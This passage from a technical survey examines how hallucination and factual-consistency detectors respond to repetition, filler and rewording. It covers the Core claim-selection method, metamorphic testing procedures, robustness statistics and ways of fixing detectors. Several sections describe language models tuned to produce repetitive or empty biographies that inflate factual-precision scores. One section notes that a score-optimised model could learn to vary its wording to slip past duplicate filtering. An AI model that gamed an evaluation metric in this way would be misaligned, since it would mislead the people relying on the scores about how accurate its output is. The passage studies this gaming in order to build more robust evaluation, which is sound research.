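That advice helps expose models that generate too little text, but it is less useful against repetition, because a biography that repeats itself has a high fact count and looks thorough.

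Some later metrics include the number of facts in the score, so repetition can raise the score even more. As Liu and colleagues explain, the SAFE metric sets a target number of facts, K, and combines precision with recall. Suppose K is 20 and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 100%. The original biography above has a precision of 50% and a recall of 5/20, or 25%, so their harmonic mean, F1, is 33%. With the ten restatements, precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. Repetition therefore adds 42 points to F1, compared with 25 points to precision alone, unless duplicates are removed first.

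### Models tuned to write empty biographies

In *Core*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tuned language models to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies, to test how far this could raise factual precision. They report that Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% with ordinary biographies to 83.0% with uninformative ones and 78.0% with repetitive ones.

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% factual precision with uninformative text. On a leaderboard, it would have scored 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral model, although its biographies would have been far less informative. A model can evidently achieve high factual precision with little knowledge of its subjects.

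Another experiment compared clean biographies with corrupted ones, which contained more errors. A sound metric should rank the clean versions higher, but adding uninformative or repetitive sentences to the corrupted biographies moved them above the clean ones.

It doesn't take an absurd amount of padding for a corrupted version to outscore the clean one. Suppose each version makes 30 claims, and the source supports 21 in the clean version (70%) and 15 in the corrupted one (50%). Adding 21 safe claims to the corrupted version gives it 36 supported claims out of 51, or 71%. If the clean version scored 90% instead, the corrupted one would need more than 120 safe claims, which a reader would notice. Less padding is needed when the clean version is fairly inaccurate.

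This design does not need human scores, because the correct order of the clean and corrupted versions is known in advance. Jiang and colleagues consider human scores hard to obtain for factual precision. Annotators either work from vague instructions or see claims that a language model has already extracted, which may influence them. However, the experiment can only show whether a metric resists particular tricks, not whether its scores match human judgment on ordinary texts.

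### How Core selects claims

The remedy that they propose, also called Core, sits between the splitting step and the checking step. It decides which claims should count:

1. An NLI model compares the claims with each other. If one claim entails another, at most one of the two may stay.
2. Each claim receives a weight for how informative it is. To set the weights, Core uses "bleached" claims, bland statements that hold for almost any subject. A claim that adds little to these gets a low weight.
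3. A program chooses the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight.
4. The checker then looks only at the chosen claims, and the score is the share of these that the source supports.

The third step is an integer programme, a type of optimisation problem in which the answers must be whole numbers. In simplified form, let xᵢ be 1 if claim i stays and 0 if it goes, and let wᵢ be its weight. The program has to

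maximise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

The table applies this to a short text about Phyllis Schlafly, who died in Missouri at 92. The weights are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Supported? | Weight | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phyllis Schlafly was a person. | Yes | 0 | No |
| Phyllis Schlafly was a conservative. | Yes | 1 | No |
| Phyllis Schlafly was a leading conservative. | Yes | 2 | Yes |
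| Phyllis Schlafly has died. | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| Phyllis Schlafly died in Missouri. | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Phyllis Schlafly died aged 87. | No | 2.5 | Yes |

The source supports five of six claims (83%) without the selection and two of three (67%) with it. The selection removes the general claims because more specific claims entail them and have higher weights.

Deleting duplicates one at a time would be simpler, but the result could depend on the order of deletion. Suppose the text also said that Schlafly "died in Missouri, aged 87". That claim entails both "died in Missouri" and "died aged 87", so Core must keep either the combined claim or the two separate ones. It chooses by comparing their total weights.

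In the earlier example with ten restatements, a perfect NLI model would leave only one copy of the repeated claim, and the score would fall back from 75% to 50%.

With Core, the reported score was 49.6% for ordinary Mistral biographies, and 36.2% and 21.9% for the two kinds of gamed biography. The gamed versions therefore scored 13 to 28 points lower than the ordinary ones, whereas without Core they had scored 24 to 29 points higher. The corrupted biographies also no longer scored higher than the clean ones.

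The ordinary biographies also lost 4.4 points. Some may have contained accidental repetition or trivial claims, but the table suggests another cause: a false specific claim can displace a true general one. "Died aged 87" entails "has died" and weighs more, so if the age is wrong, the text gets no credit for correctly saying that the person died. It is debatable whether this is fair. The source supports the claim that Schlafly had died, but any text that gives an age at death also makes that claim.

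The same effect could help explain why the gamed biographies scored lower than the ordinary ones. If Core had only cancelled the effect of the padding, all three might have scored similarly. The specific claims remaining in the gamed biographies must have been wrong more often, perhaps because the tuning did not reward the models for getting them right. A low score after selection may also be based on only a few claims per biography.

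### What Core inherits from NLI models

Core needs an NLI model to recognise when two claims mean the same thing. The several weaknesses of these models described in earlier sections can cause it to miss repeated claims or to treat different claims as repeats.

A model that relies on word overlap may merge claims that differ. "Schlafly criticised Nixon" and "Nixon criticised Schlafly" share all their words, and if the model predicts that one entails the other, Core will drop one, making the score too high if the dropped claim is the false one.

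An NLI model that is biased against paraphrase may treat restatements as separate claims. In tests by Rajaee and colleagues, RoBERTa missed 31% of entailments when the two sentences had few words in common. If Core excludes a restatement when it detects entailment in either direction, and if errors in the two directions are independent, Core would miss about one such pair in ten. The errors are probably not independent, so the true share could be higher. A language model optimised for a higher score could learn to vary its wording, which would be harder for Core to detect than plain repetition.

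Jiang and colleagues tried different NLI models and found that the choice made little difference to Core's scores. This suggests that users don't have to search for the right model. It is weaker evidence that the models are accurate, because models with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

The number of comparisons may also be large. Comparing every claim with every other in both directions takes 650 comparisons for a biography with 26 claims and 1,640 for one with 41. NLI models are small, so this is still practical for a short text, but the total grows with the square of the number of claims.

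### The repetition experiment in The Illusion of Progress

*The Illusion of Progress* reports an experiment in which researchers duplicated sentences in a Mistral model's answers. The duplication added no new claims, but AUROC rose on all three question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | No repeats | 1 repeat | 2 repeats | 4 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
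| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

AUROC depends on the labels as well as the scores, so it can rise even if every score stays the same. A higher AUROC is therefore not evidence that detectors give repeated text higher scores.

Here the labels probably changed. The paper uses the result to show that repetition can manipulate ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. This suggests that answers were labelled as correct or incorrect based on their ROUGE scores. Suppose, for example, that the reference answer has two words and the model's four-word answer contains both. The share of the answer found in the reference is 2/4, the share of the reference found in the answer is 2/2, and their harmonic mean is 0.67. If the model's answer appears twice, the first share falls to 2/8 and the harmonic mean to 0.40. With a cutoff of 0.5, the added length would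 cause a correct answer to be labelled a hallucination.

Labels of this kind would increasingly separate short answers from long ones. The AUROC of any detector whose scores follow length would then rise, even though the detector was no better at finding errors. This explanation fits the paper's broader finding that simple length statistics do surprisingly well, but changes in the detector's own scores could also explain part of the rise.

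Either way, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores, because four repeats were enough to raise the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, which looks excellent. It provides no direct evidence about how SummaC or AlignScore would score repetitive text.

### Predictions for detectors that average over sentences

The effect of repetition on those detectors follows from how they combine sentence scores. A detector that scores each sentence separately against the same source will give an exact copy of a sentence the same score as the original. If the detector averages these scores, a repeated sentence counts once for each time it appears.

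In the example from Laban and colleagues, SummaC-ZS gave three summary sentences scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which shows the size of the effect. The last column of the table is the share of sentences that score above 0.5, which is how a user might sum up MiniCheck's verdicts.

| Change to the summary | Mean | Minimum | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.04 | 67% |
| Second sentence repeated once | 0.75 | 0.04 | 75% |
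| Second sentence repeated five times | 0.87 | 0.04 | 88% |
| Third sentence repeated once | 0.51 | 0.04 | 50% |
| Third sentence repeated five times | 0.28 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Whole summary repeated | 0.67 | 0.04 | 67% |

Repeating a supported sentence should raise the score, and repeating an unsupported one should lower it. But in a summary that averages 0.90, repeating an accurate paraphrase that scores 0.70 would lower the mean.

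Repeating the whole summary should not change a detector's score under any of the three rules, because every sentence gains the same number of copies. If the score did change, something other than the averaging would have to be the cause, such as how the program splits the text.

These predictions apply to SummaC-ZS, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and UniEval's consistency score, and to MiniCheck if the user reports the share of sentences that passed.

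QA-based metrics may be less affected by exact repetition. QAGS, for example, removes duplicate questions before it answers any, so a second copy of a sentence should add little. A restatement in different words could still lead to new questions with the same answer.

No published experiment seems to have tested the predictions by repeating whole sentences and scoring the result with SummaC, AlignScore or MiniCheck. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* tests seven edits, but none of them is repetition. The closest one rewrites the text with a less varied vocabulary without adding sentences, and it changed MiniCheck's scores very little.

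*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports that adding sentences copied from the source to faulty summaries inflates their scores on most detectors, though not on QuestEval or the ChatGPT judge. This is the best indirect evidence on the effect of repetition. If a detector averages sentence scores and a new supported sentence raises the mean, repeating an existing sentence with the same score must raise it by the same amount.

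Earlier researchers tested repetition mostly on other metrics and with a different aim. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) repeated sentences and phrases in summaries and found that most metrics' scores hardly changed. They considered this a failure because a good summary shouldn't repeat itself. They are right about measures of overall quality, but a factual consistency score should stay the same because a repeated sentence has as much support as it had the first time.

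Tianxing He and colleagues also tested a change that should lower scores. They added copies of a summary's last four words to its end and found that this could raise its BARTScore, which measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model. In the version that predicts the summary from its source, the original summaries' scores correspond to a typical probability of 25% per word. This fell to 23% with ten copies, then rose to 29% with 20 and 34% with 30. A language model assigns a phrase a higher probability after many repetitions, so the added copies raise the average.

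That study included UniEval and does not list it among the metrics that failed the repetition test. This doesn't contradict the prediction for UniEval, because the test added fragments rather than complete sentences that the source supports. A detector could reject a broken phrase and still count a well-formed true sentence each time it appears.

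## How to test a detector for surface sensitivity

No published experiment seems to test one detector against rewording, filler and repetition together, so anyone who plans to rely on a detector will probably have to test it themselves. They can use what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs instead of comparing each output with a known right answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules from 44 papers. Some apply directly to hallucination detectors. For example, giving a program the same text twice should not change its verdict, and joining a false text to another text should not make it true.

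### Step one: build matched texts

For each source, the tester needs a text with an unsupported statement, a corrected version of that text, and several edits of each that preserve its meaning. GenAudit already contains machine-written summaries with human corrections. For BUMP, annotators instead added an error to a reference summary. Some reference summaries may already have contained errors, but the altered version always has one more, so it should always score lower than the original.

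Another option is to keep the claim and change the evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images can tell if a table or figure supports a claim from a scientific paper. The dataset pairs each claim with a figure that supports it and an altered figure that refutes it, so the same wording occurs equally often under both labels.

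A language model made two kinds of harmless edit. It rewrote whole claims, for instance to improve the grammar or make the tone more cautious, and it inserted single words such as "notably" into otherwise unchanged claims. Whole rewrites are closer to everyday use, but inserting a single word makes it easier to tell what changed the score. Each kind of rewrite used five differently worded prompts, so that the results wouldn't depend on one prompt.

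A harmless edit of the uncorrected text has to keep the error, but a rewriter who shortens the text may drop the error by accident. The prompts in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* forbid leaving out any information, even when they ask for a more concise text. This is hard to do, so the tester still has to check that the error is there after the edit.

### Step two: check the edits

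A faulty edit can make a sound detector appear to fail. Cho and colleagues checked 967 apparent failures of language models by hand and found that 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little.

People also make faulty edits. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants changed words in film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. About half of the attempts succeeded, but according to independent judges, only 58% of the successful ones kept the original sentiment.

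Even a few faulty edits can cause many of the apparent failures. Suppose that 2% of edits are faulty, and that a detector changes its verdict on all of those and on 2% of the valid ones. About half of the changed verdicts then come from faulty edits.

A common automatic check uses an NLI model to test whether the original and reworded texts entail each other. This is partly circular if the detector is also built on an NLI model. Suppose a tester has 100 valid rewordings, and the detector's NLI model mishandles 20 of them. If the tester filters the rewordings with the same model, it might reject 15 of those 20, because wording that causes an error in one comparison often causes an error in another. If it also rejects 5 of the 80 it handled correctly, 80 rewordings remain and the detector fails on 5 of them. The tester then measures a failure rate of about 6% instead of 20%.

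The filter can also make a detector look more stable than it is by accepting edits that change the meaning. An NLI model that is not very sensitive to word order may accept a version that swaps subject and object. If the detector then gives both versions the same score, the test counts this as stability, although one of them may be false.

The check is only partly circular, because the filter compares two versions of a claim without using the source. Arakelyan and colleagues found many inconsistent verdicts even though the rewordings had passed a filter that used the same model. A different NLI model would make a better filter, but it may have similar weaknesses if it was trained on the same datasets.

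Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, compared an NLI filter with human judgement on edits used to test text classifiers. The filter accepted 189 edits, and people judged 179 of them (94.7%) valid. It rejected 108, but people judged 66 of those valid too, so the filter discarded 27% of the valid edits.

On film reviews, deleting an influential word changed one classifier's verdict in 17.6% of attempts. With the NLI filter and a second filter for unnatural language, the figure was 1.7%. Most of the difference probably comes from invalid edits, but the filters must also have removed some real failures.

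Human checkers need a precise question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking them whether an edit preserves the meaning, rather than how similar the two texts are. Similar texts can differ in meaning, as "aged 87" and "aged 92" do. Wu and colleagues told annotators who were unsure to consider whether any evidence could support one version but not the other. By that standard, adding "approximately" to "20%" changes the meaning.

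Their annotators found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of judgments, but they differed greatly in strictness. The most lenient reported a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and the strictest in 32.7%. At least two people should therefore check each edit and have an agreed way to settle disagreements.

For a hallucination detector, the checkers should also read the source, because an edit can weaken a supported claim without making it unsupported. For an uncorrected text, they should confirm that the original error is still there and that the edit hasn't added others. They shouldn't see the detector's scores, because they might then be harsher on edits that changed the score.

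### Step three: add controls

Additions need controls of equal length, so that the tester can separate the effect of their content from the effect of added length. In the text "Phyllis Schlafly died at home. She was 87 years old.", the source supports only the first sentence. The table lists five additions to this text, each five words long, and shows how each should affect the verdict on the whole text and the share of its sentences that the source supports.

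| Addition | Sentence | Verdict on the whole text | Share supported (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant to the error | She was a leading conservative. | Still unsupported | 67% |
| False | She was a leading socialist. | Still unsupported | 33% |
| Empty filler | This is worth noting here. | Still unsupported | 50%, leaving out the filler |
| Supported sentence repeated | Phyllis Schlafly died at home. | Still unsupported | 67%, or 50% without duplicates |
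| Unsupported sentence repeated | She was 87 years old. | Still unsupported | 33%, or 50% without duplicates |

The tester has to decide in advance which of the two the score is supposed to measure. The tester should also make the same additions to the corrected text. Whichever of the two the score measures, the false sentence should lower the corrected text's score, and the other four additions should leave it unchanged.

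It helps to add the true sentence in two separate tests, copied from the source in one and reworded in the other. If only the copy raises the score, the detector is probably responding to word overlap.

Adding filler changes several surface features at once, so a change in score doesn't show which one caused it. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) examines the tests that append phrases such as "and true is true" to NLI examples. A model with hand-built features for word overlap and negation did not do much worse on these tests than on ordinary examples, which suggests that the phrases also affect models in ways other than word overlap and negation.

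### Five statistics

Let D(t) be the detector's score for a text t. For each of n sources, u is the uncorrected text and c is the corrected one. There are N harmless edits in total, and each edit e has an original t, either u or c.

The mean signed change shows whether harmless edits push scores in one direction:

S = (1/N) Σ [D(e) − D(t)]

Rises and falls cancel in this average, so an erratic detector can have a mean signed change of zero. The mean absolute change ignores the direction:

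A = (1/N) Σ |D(e) − D(t)|

Testers should also report signed score changes separately for supported and unsupported texts. When Wu and colleagues had claims rewritten for fluency, Gemma 4 31B's average score fell by 0.016 for supported claims and rose by 0.022 for refuted ones. The overall average rose by only 0.003, but the gap between supported and refuted claims shrank by 0.038. The share of claims that the model judged correctly with both figures fell from 61.0% to 57.9%.

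The flip rate F is the share of harmless edits for which D(e) and D(t) are on opposite sides of a fixed threshold. It matters most to users who see only a verdict, but it misses score changes that don't cross the threshold. In the same experiments, cautious rewriting raised all 11 models' scores for refuted claims, usually by 0.04 to 0.09. But most flip rates were below 15%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1 and small changes rarely moved them across 0.5.

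Flip rates can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. For one small model, rewriting refuted claims to impress reviewers left the average score unchanged to three decimal places, but 16.7% of the verdicts flipped. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests language models on paraphrased questions, reports flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right.

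The next statistic compares harmless edits with corrections:

R = A / G, where G = (1/n) Σ [D(c) − D(u)]

A ratio of 0.2 means that a harmless edit typically moves the score a fifth as much as a correction raises it. If the ratio is near 1, a change in score is weak evidence of whether the facts have improved. The ratio is meaningless if G is close to zero or negative, so the tester should report G as well. QuestEval would have this problem because its scores barely change when errors are corrected.

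Finally, W is the share of sources for which the corrected text scores higher than the uncorrected text and all of its harmless edits:

D(c) > max[D(u), D(e₁), …, D(eₖ)]

This test is stricter than the ranking test in *BUMP*, which compares the faithful text with only one unfaithful version. It also gets harder as k grows, so results are comparable only when k is the same. If each edit independently has a 5% chance of outscoring the corrected text, W is at most 95% with one edit and 77% with five.

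### An invented example

The scores below are invented. Each text has two harmless edits, a paraphrase and a reordering, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Source | Uncorrected | Paraphrased | Reordered | Corrected | Paraphrased | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
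| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

There are 16 harmless edits. For example, paraphrasing the first uncorrected text raises its score by 0.16, and reordering it lowers the score by 0.10.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed change, S | 0.00 / 16 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute change, A | 1.60 / 16 | 0.10 |
| Flip rate, F | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Mean gain from correction, G | (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.04) / 4 | 0.11 |
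| Ratio, R | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Corrected text outranks all others, W | 1 of 4 | 25% |

A harmless edit moves this detector's score almost as much as a correction does. For three of the four sources, paraphrasing the false text raises its score above that of the corrected text, so a developer who generated several drafts and kept the one with the highest score could easily keep an error. The detector looks perfectly stable on the mean signed change and the flip rate, and it scores every corrected text higher than the uncorrected one, so these checks would not reveal the problem.

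The flip rate of zero also depends on the threshold. At 0.7, three of the 16 verdicts would flip, or 19%.

### Significance, domains and overlap

Four sources are far too few for a real test, and even with hundreds, some differences will be due to chance. The tester should use paired tests, which measure the difference between each text and its edited version. Comparing two separate averages could hide a small, consistent effect behind the much larger differences between easy and hard texts.

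*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses three paired tests for different kinds of data. For scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether rises or falls dominate. For verdicts, there is McNemar's test. If x verdicts change from pass to fail and y from fail to pass, its statistic is

(x − y)² / (x + y)

If 40 verdicts change one way and 20 the other, McNemar's statistic is 6.7, and a value at least that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If 40 change each way, the statistic is zero even though 80 verdicts have changed, so McNemar's test can't replace the flip rate.

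The third test, the paired bootstrap, works for any of the five statistics. A program draws thousands of random samples of the sources, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

Each draw should include a source together with all its edits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. If each source has ten edits and their score changes have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3 times what it would be if the edits were independent. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, the factor can exceed three when an evaluation samples the same item repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for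 paired and clustered errors.

Testing many edits and detectors also produces some statistically significant results by chance. One of Wu and colleagues' tables involves 154 significance tests. At the 5% level, about eight would be significant even if rewriting had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests.

A tester can show that a detector is stable by deciding in advance how large a change is acceptable, say 0.02, and checking that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. A non-significant result isn't enough, since the sample may be too small to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits and includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

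A null test matters most for LLM judges, whose answers can vary between runs. Suppose a judge is equally likely to accept or reject a claim on each run, and the claim passes if at least five of ten runs accept it. Two sets of ten runs on the same unedited text will then give different verdicts 47% of the time. Some of the flips that Wu and colleagues counted may come from this variation, because their scores were also based on ten random runs.

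An average over all texts can hide a weakness in one domain. Gabriel and colleagues therefore ran their tests separately for each domain and type of error. Godbole and Jia grouped their datasets by task and split each group into five bins by word overlap. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. In a test with edits, each edited text should go in the same bin as its original. Paraphrasing lowers overlap, so binning edited texts by their own overlap would separate many of them from their originals.

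### Tracing the cause

If adding a sentence raises the score, the tester can check whether the detector is averaging sentence scores by scoring each sentence alone. If the mean of these scores matches the score of the whole text, averaging explains the increase. The tester can also check against the repetition controls, because averaging predicts how each repeat should change the score.

To find out why an empty phrase scores high even before averaging, the tester can score several fillers of equal length against both the right source and an unrelated one. The fillers can include any phrases found by searching for text that the detector scores highly. If a phrase scores 0.95 against both sources, its score doesn't depend on the source. If only some fillers score high, their wording is probably the cause, but if all of them do, the detector more likely treats text without checkable claims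 as supported. The tester can also insert the phrase into an existing sentence, so that averaging over sentences doesn't affect the result.

If the effect disappears among edits that all the human checkers approved, faulty edits probably caused it. Wu and colleagues ran a rougher version of this check on cautious rewriting, which raised one model's average score for supported claims by 0.062. They used a simple rule to flag rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or a comparison, as in "roughly 30%". The score rose by 0.080 for flagged rewrites and 0.055 for the rest, so such hedges explain only a small part of the rise. Separating out faulty edits would also help settle how much detectors really penalise negation.

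With long sources, chunking may be the cause. Godbole and Jia calculated how much of a claim's word overlap with its source was lost when they split the source into chunks. Among claims that lost some overlap, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets.

### Public test suites

Existing test suites cover parts of this procedure. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase correct answers and then add errors in four stages. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781. By the last stage, the answer also includes the false claim that the colonies freed themselves from Spanish rule.

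Scores should fall at every stage. One RAGAS metric splits each answer into claims and compares them with the correct answer. On 100 questions, its scores had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the stages, where −1 is perfect. The correlations for six LLM judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. The judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about today's leading models.

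The suite has no fact-preserving edits to compare with the errors, though Gharsallah and colleagues plan to add some. They acknowledge that a metric can track errors accurately and still give higher scores for content-free sentences, so a full test needs both kinds of edit.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also grades its errors by degree. Its prompts require a record of what was changed in each text, which should make the changes easier to check.

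Most of the edits described here change only the text being checked. A survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, distinguishes between attacks that change the claim, the evidence, or both. A fuller test would therefore also include harmless edits to the source, such as adding an unrelated paragraph at the top.

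## Remedies and their costs

A developer whose detector reacts to surface changes can retrain it, combine its sentence scores differently, correct its results with hand-labelled examples, or replace it with an LLM judge. Researchers have tried all four, but they have mostly measured accuracy and rarely checked whether the remedy made scores more stable under rewording or padding.

### Training against a shortcut

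In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found that detectors' scores followed density, the average length of copied stretches, more closely than they followed human ratings. They then used gradient reversal to try to train a detector that ignores density. The technique comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which used it to stop a classifier from depending on which collection its data came from.

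The model has an encoder, which turns the source and the summary into a list of numbers, and two predictors that use them. One predicts whether the summary is consistent with the source, and the other predicts the summary's density. During training, each predictor's error produces a gradient, which gives how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Training normally changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

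Between the encoder and the density predictor is a reversal layer. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, where λ is a positive constant. The density predictor therefore gets as good as it can at predicting density, while the encoder changes so as to make this harder. Each encoder weight θ changes by

−μ · (∂L_c/∂θ − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ)

where L_c is the error in predicting consistency, L_d the error in predicting density, and μ the step size.

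Suppose the two gradients for some weight are −0.2 and −0.5, so raising the weight would reduce both errors. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and training lowers the weight even though this makes consistency harder to predict. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is −0.1, and training raises the weight. A larger λ removes more of the shortcut but may also remove useful information, because copied text is more often faithful.

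Durmus and colleagues tested the new detector by counting how often it ranked pairs of summarisers in the same order as human raters. Among summarisers that are faithful without copying much, it ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 37.9% for an earlier detector and 27.7% for another, FactCC-Electra. Across all pairs it ranked 85.3% correctly, compared with 77.9% for FactCC-Electra, so removing the shortcut did not reduce overall accuracy here.

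The gain is large, but the earlier detectors were worse than guessing at ranking faithful summarisers that paraphrase. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, and the new detector did only somewhat better. The method removes only a shortcut that the developer has identified and can measure, so a detector that no longer uses density could still rely on length or negation. Because the experiment ranked summarisers, it doesn't show how much rewording a single summary changes the detector's score.

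### Training on varied and difficult examples

Most recent detectors learn from errors written by a language model. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that a fixed generator keeps producing the same kinds of error, which soon become easy for the detector to catch. The paper instead lets the generator evolve along with the detector, which should make it harder for the detector to rely on features of one generator's style. The training data also need supported claims in unfamiliar wording, because harder errors alone don't teach a detector to accept harmless rewordings.

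Si and colleagues filtered their training data for variety. They grouped pairs of documents and claims by similarity and used the most central pair in each group as a probe. They kept a training example only if showing it to the model made the correct label more likely for at least half of the probes. This filter and two others, for correct labels and useful explanations, reduced the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

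Without the variety filter, the detector's average macro-F1 fell from 86.4 to 85.0, and the standard deviation across the twelve tasks rose from 4.6 to 6.4. Varied data therefore made the detector more consistent across tasks, but these figures don't measure its consistency across different wordings of one claim.

In their closest test of rewording, GPT-4.1 rewrote each claim so that it could be understood on its own, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name. Average macro-F1 hardly changed: it stayed at 86.4 for their own detector and fell from 80.7 to 80.6 for MiniCheck and from 75.6 to 75.4 for AlignScore. This is mildly reassuring, but many of the claims probably needed little rewriting, and opposite changes can offset each other in an average, as they did in the experiment by Verma and colleagues.

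Lin, Hong and colleagues trained a detector to give paraphrases similar scores, but their evidence has the same gap, since the gain they report is in benchmark F1, which does not measure stability. Training on varied wording is sensible, but published results mostly show gains in accuracy rather than stability.

### Stricter rules for combining sentences

A developer can stop dilution without retraining by passing a text only if every sentence passes. Filler and copied sentences then can't hide an error, just as Core's claim selection stops repetition from raising a score. But this rule causes more false alarms. At the 5% false-alarm rate per sentence from the earlier example, only 36% of fully supported 20-sentence texts pass.

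For 90% of these texts to pass, the false-alarm rate per sentence would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of what it was. The developer could reach that rate by lowering the threshold for each sentence, but the detector would then miss more errors.

Another option is to tolerate a few rejected sentences. The table assumes that the detector rejects 80% of unsupported sentences.

| Rejected sentences tolerated | Text with 20 supported sentences passes | Text with 19 supported and one unsupported sentence is rejected |
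|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 92% |
| One | 74% | 55% |
| Two | 92% | 21% |

Tolerating one rejected sentence doubles the share of accurate texts that pass, but it lets through almost half of the texts with an error. The strictest rule's 92% rejection rate for texts with an error overstates how well it detects errors, because false alarms on the 19 supported sentences would by themselves reject 62% of these texts. If the tolerance grew with the length of the text, dilution would return, because a writer could add sentences to raise the number of rejections allowed.

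The strict rule is more practical if a person reviews the rejected sentences. In a 20-sentence text, a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm on average, which a reviewer can check quickly. Human review may be acceptable for letters to patients, but not for a million search answers or a training reward that the program has to calculate automatically.

Taking the minimum sentence score also makes a bias against paraphrase more harmful. Suppose 19 sentences each score 0.95 and an accurate paraphrase scores 0.30. The paraphrase lowers the mean only to 0.92, but it lowers the minimum to 0.30. Taking the minimum stops padding from raising the overall score, but it also lets one misjudged sentence determine that score.

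Checking each fact within a sentence separately adds little. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each claim into separate facts and counted the claim as supported only if every fact was. Macro-F1 rose by 0.5 points for AlignScore and 0.1 for MiniCheck, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.2. For most users, this wouldn't justify an extra language model call for every claim.

### Correcting results with labelled data

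Godbole and Jia found that detectors often misestimate how reliable a system is, and they urge users to check a detector by hand in their own domain before using it. Users can also use the labels from this check to correct the detector's results. The simplest correction is to move the threshold until the detector passes about the right share of claims. Another is to keep the threshold and adjust the estimated share of supported claims for the detector's known error rates.

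*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for this adjustment, which comes from earlier work in statistics. If p is the share of claims that the detector passes, q₁ its true positive rate and q₀ its true negative rate, the corrected share of supported claims is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Two detectors estimated the share of faulty summaries from the interview summariser described earlier at 19% and 79%. The formula would correct both estimates to the true share of 49% if the detectors' error rates were measured on that summariser's own output.

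The correction is much less reliable when the detector is weak or the labelled sample is small. GPT-4 Turbo has a true positive rate of 68% and a true negative rate of 53% on ExpertQA, which makes the denominator only 0.21, so each point of error in the pass rate becomes nearly five points in the corrected result. If 80% of the claims are supported and the user measured the true positive rate on 100 labelled supported claims, sampling error in that rate alone gives the corrected result a standard error of about 18 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability for detectors with a small denominator.

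A bigger problem is that a surface-sensitive detector's error rates on one system may not apply to another. Suppose two summarisers are equally accurate, but one copies from the source and the other paraphrases. The detector marks more of the copied claims as supported, whether or not they are. The figures below are invented, and the correction uses error rates from an even mix of both summarisers' output.

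| | Copies | Paraphrases | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really supported | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Supported claims that pass | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Pass rate before correction | 76% | 58% | 67% |
| Corrected estimate | 94% | 66% | 80% |

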